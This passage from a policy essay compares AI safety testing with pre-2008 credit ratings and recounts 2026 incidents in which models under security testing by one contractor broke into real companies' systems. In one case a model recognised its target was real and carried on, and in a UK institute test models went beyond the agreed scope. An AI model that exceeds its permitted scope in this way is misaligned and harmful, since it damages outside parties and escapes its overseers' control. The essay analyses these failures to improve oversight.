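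They propose a similar division of work for AI. Public bodies would take part directly in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's inner workings, while private auditors would handle most governance and security reviews under public supervision. They estimate that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this. The SEC program for the five investment banks had about 25. Their comparison of existing regimes describes how the work is divided but does not measure which regimes are effective.

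### How closely the parts match

| Before 2008 | AI testing | How close is the match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The issuer paid for the credit rating | The developer runs the test or pays a contractor | Close, because the evaluator depends on the firm it evaluates |
| A bank's own VaR model helped set its capital | A developer's internal evaluation informs its own safety decisions | Partial, because a bank could compare VaR with its trading losses every day, while a developer has no daily check on a rare danger |
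| Several agencies' rules used one rating | Several governments can receive results from the same tests | Partial, because each government can interpret the results differently |

AI developers can also gain by publishing only their best test results, much as arrangers gained by shopping for ratings. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which also compares evaluators with issuer-paid rating agencies, cites research by Singh and colleagues on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. In the researchers' simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. The best of 20 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so a developer that publishes only that score can look better even if the leaderboard is honest.

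### Where the comparison breaks down

AI tests have no common scale, so regulators have no equivalent of a AAA rating to write into a rule. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys in which auditors lacked shared standards and tools. Without a common scale, results are hard to compare, but a mistake in one test also does not automatically affect every regulator's decision.

A bigger difference is that AI tests mostly do not determine a price or a capital charge. Under the 2001 rule, an AAA rating let a bank hold less capital even if the bank doubted the rating. A good safety result may help an AI developer's reputation, but it usually does not reduce the developer's legal requirements.

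Some of the reforms could change that. Weil describes California's SB 813 as giving developers protection against lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards. A certificate would then be a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense. Weil's own proposal would tie insurance premiums partly to safety evaluations. Developers would have a stronger reason to seek lenient tests, although the insurer would have a reason to resist.

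Outsiders with access to an AI model can also repeat a test of it immediately, whereas a credit rating was a forecast, and investors might have to wait years to learn whether it was accurate. But developers decide who gets access and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and researchers who investigate a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Before 2008, by contrast, the better firms could value CDOs themselves without the rating agency's permission.

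### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all reached real computer systems during security tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. The company, which has about 45 employees according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, builds simulated networks and instructs a model to attack them so that developers can learn what it could do before they release it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that relatively few organisations are qualified to review developers from the inside. If few are qualified to do work like Irregular's either, competing developers will often hire the same tester.

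Anthropic published its own account in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and OpenAI did so in a post on outside testing (2026). Meta's and Google's positions below come from ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

| Developer | Public from | What happened | What the developer said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
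| Anthropic | 30 July | Three models got into the systems of three organisations | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access open, which was closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model broke into a website that shared its name with a fictional target | Irregular had misconfigured the test environment |
| Meta | Early August | A model broke into an outside service | The model did not escape a secure test environment or carry out an advanced attack |
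| Google | Mid-September | A Gemini model got into three companies' systems | The model thought the sites were part of the test and stopped before doing further damage |

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic's models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. When there were signs that this was wrong, one model recognised that its target was real and carried on, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped.

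Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models had broken out of a separate test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, some from April, in which a model had entered real systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the internet connection was open. Anthropic, a customer of Irregular, told the company about the fault on 27 July, which Anthropic's competitors had not done. Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

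A small random check would probably have missed the problem. It appeared in six of 141,006 runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of them. To find such cases reliably, an auditor would need to search all the records or monitor the network connection.

The accounts conflict about how much the incidents had in common. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says all the public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a company name without realising it matched a real web address. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios, and it describes a name clash in only one. OpenAI's incident fits Irregular's description. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe unintended internet access, so the common fault was probably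 wider than one badly chosen name.

The total number of incidents is also unclear. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected. Google's case became public six weeks later, although ETV Bharat reports that Irregular had told all the affected developers in late July. Google said it had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked. Fortune (2026) had already criticised a system in which developers evaluate their own models' safety and decide which failures matter and what the public learns.

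These incidents do show a shared point of failure. Four competing developers depended on one contractor, and a fault in its test environments affected all of them. Constantin (2026) similarly argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the events had more to do with how a supplier was managed than with four developers independently losing control of their models.

These incidents are weaker evidence of a shared blind spot like the one in 2006. Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular describe a failure to contain the tests, and none of them says that the tests made a dangerous model look safe. But a scoring mistake could spread the same way. If Irregular's tests missed a dangerous ability, a regulator with reports from four developers might think it had four independent results when it had only one.

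### A government that runs its own tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests developers' models itself. In July 2026, it had an incident in which models went beyond the agreed scope in 19 cases, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest another developer's. According to OpenAI, the institute had deliberately given models internet access so that they could work more like real attackers, but had not told them exactly how they could use it.

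The institute began the test on 25 July and found the problem on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. It contained the activity within about an hour. By contrast, the earliest incidents in Irregular's environments went undiscovered for roughly three months. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the institute knew its models were online and so had an obvious reason to watch the traffic.

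Government testers also make mistakes, but they are useful as a second check because their mistakes can differ from those of a developer's contractor. However, a government tester without a legal right of access needs the developer's cooperation, much as the FDIC needed the cooperation of the OTS at Washington Mutual.
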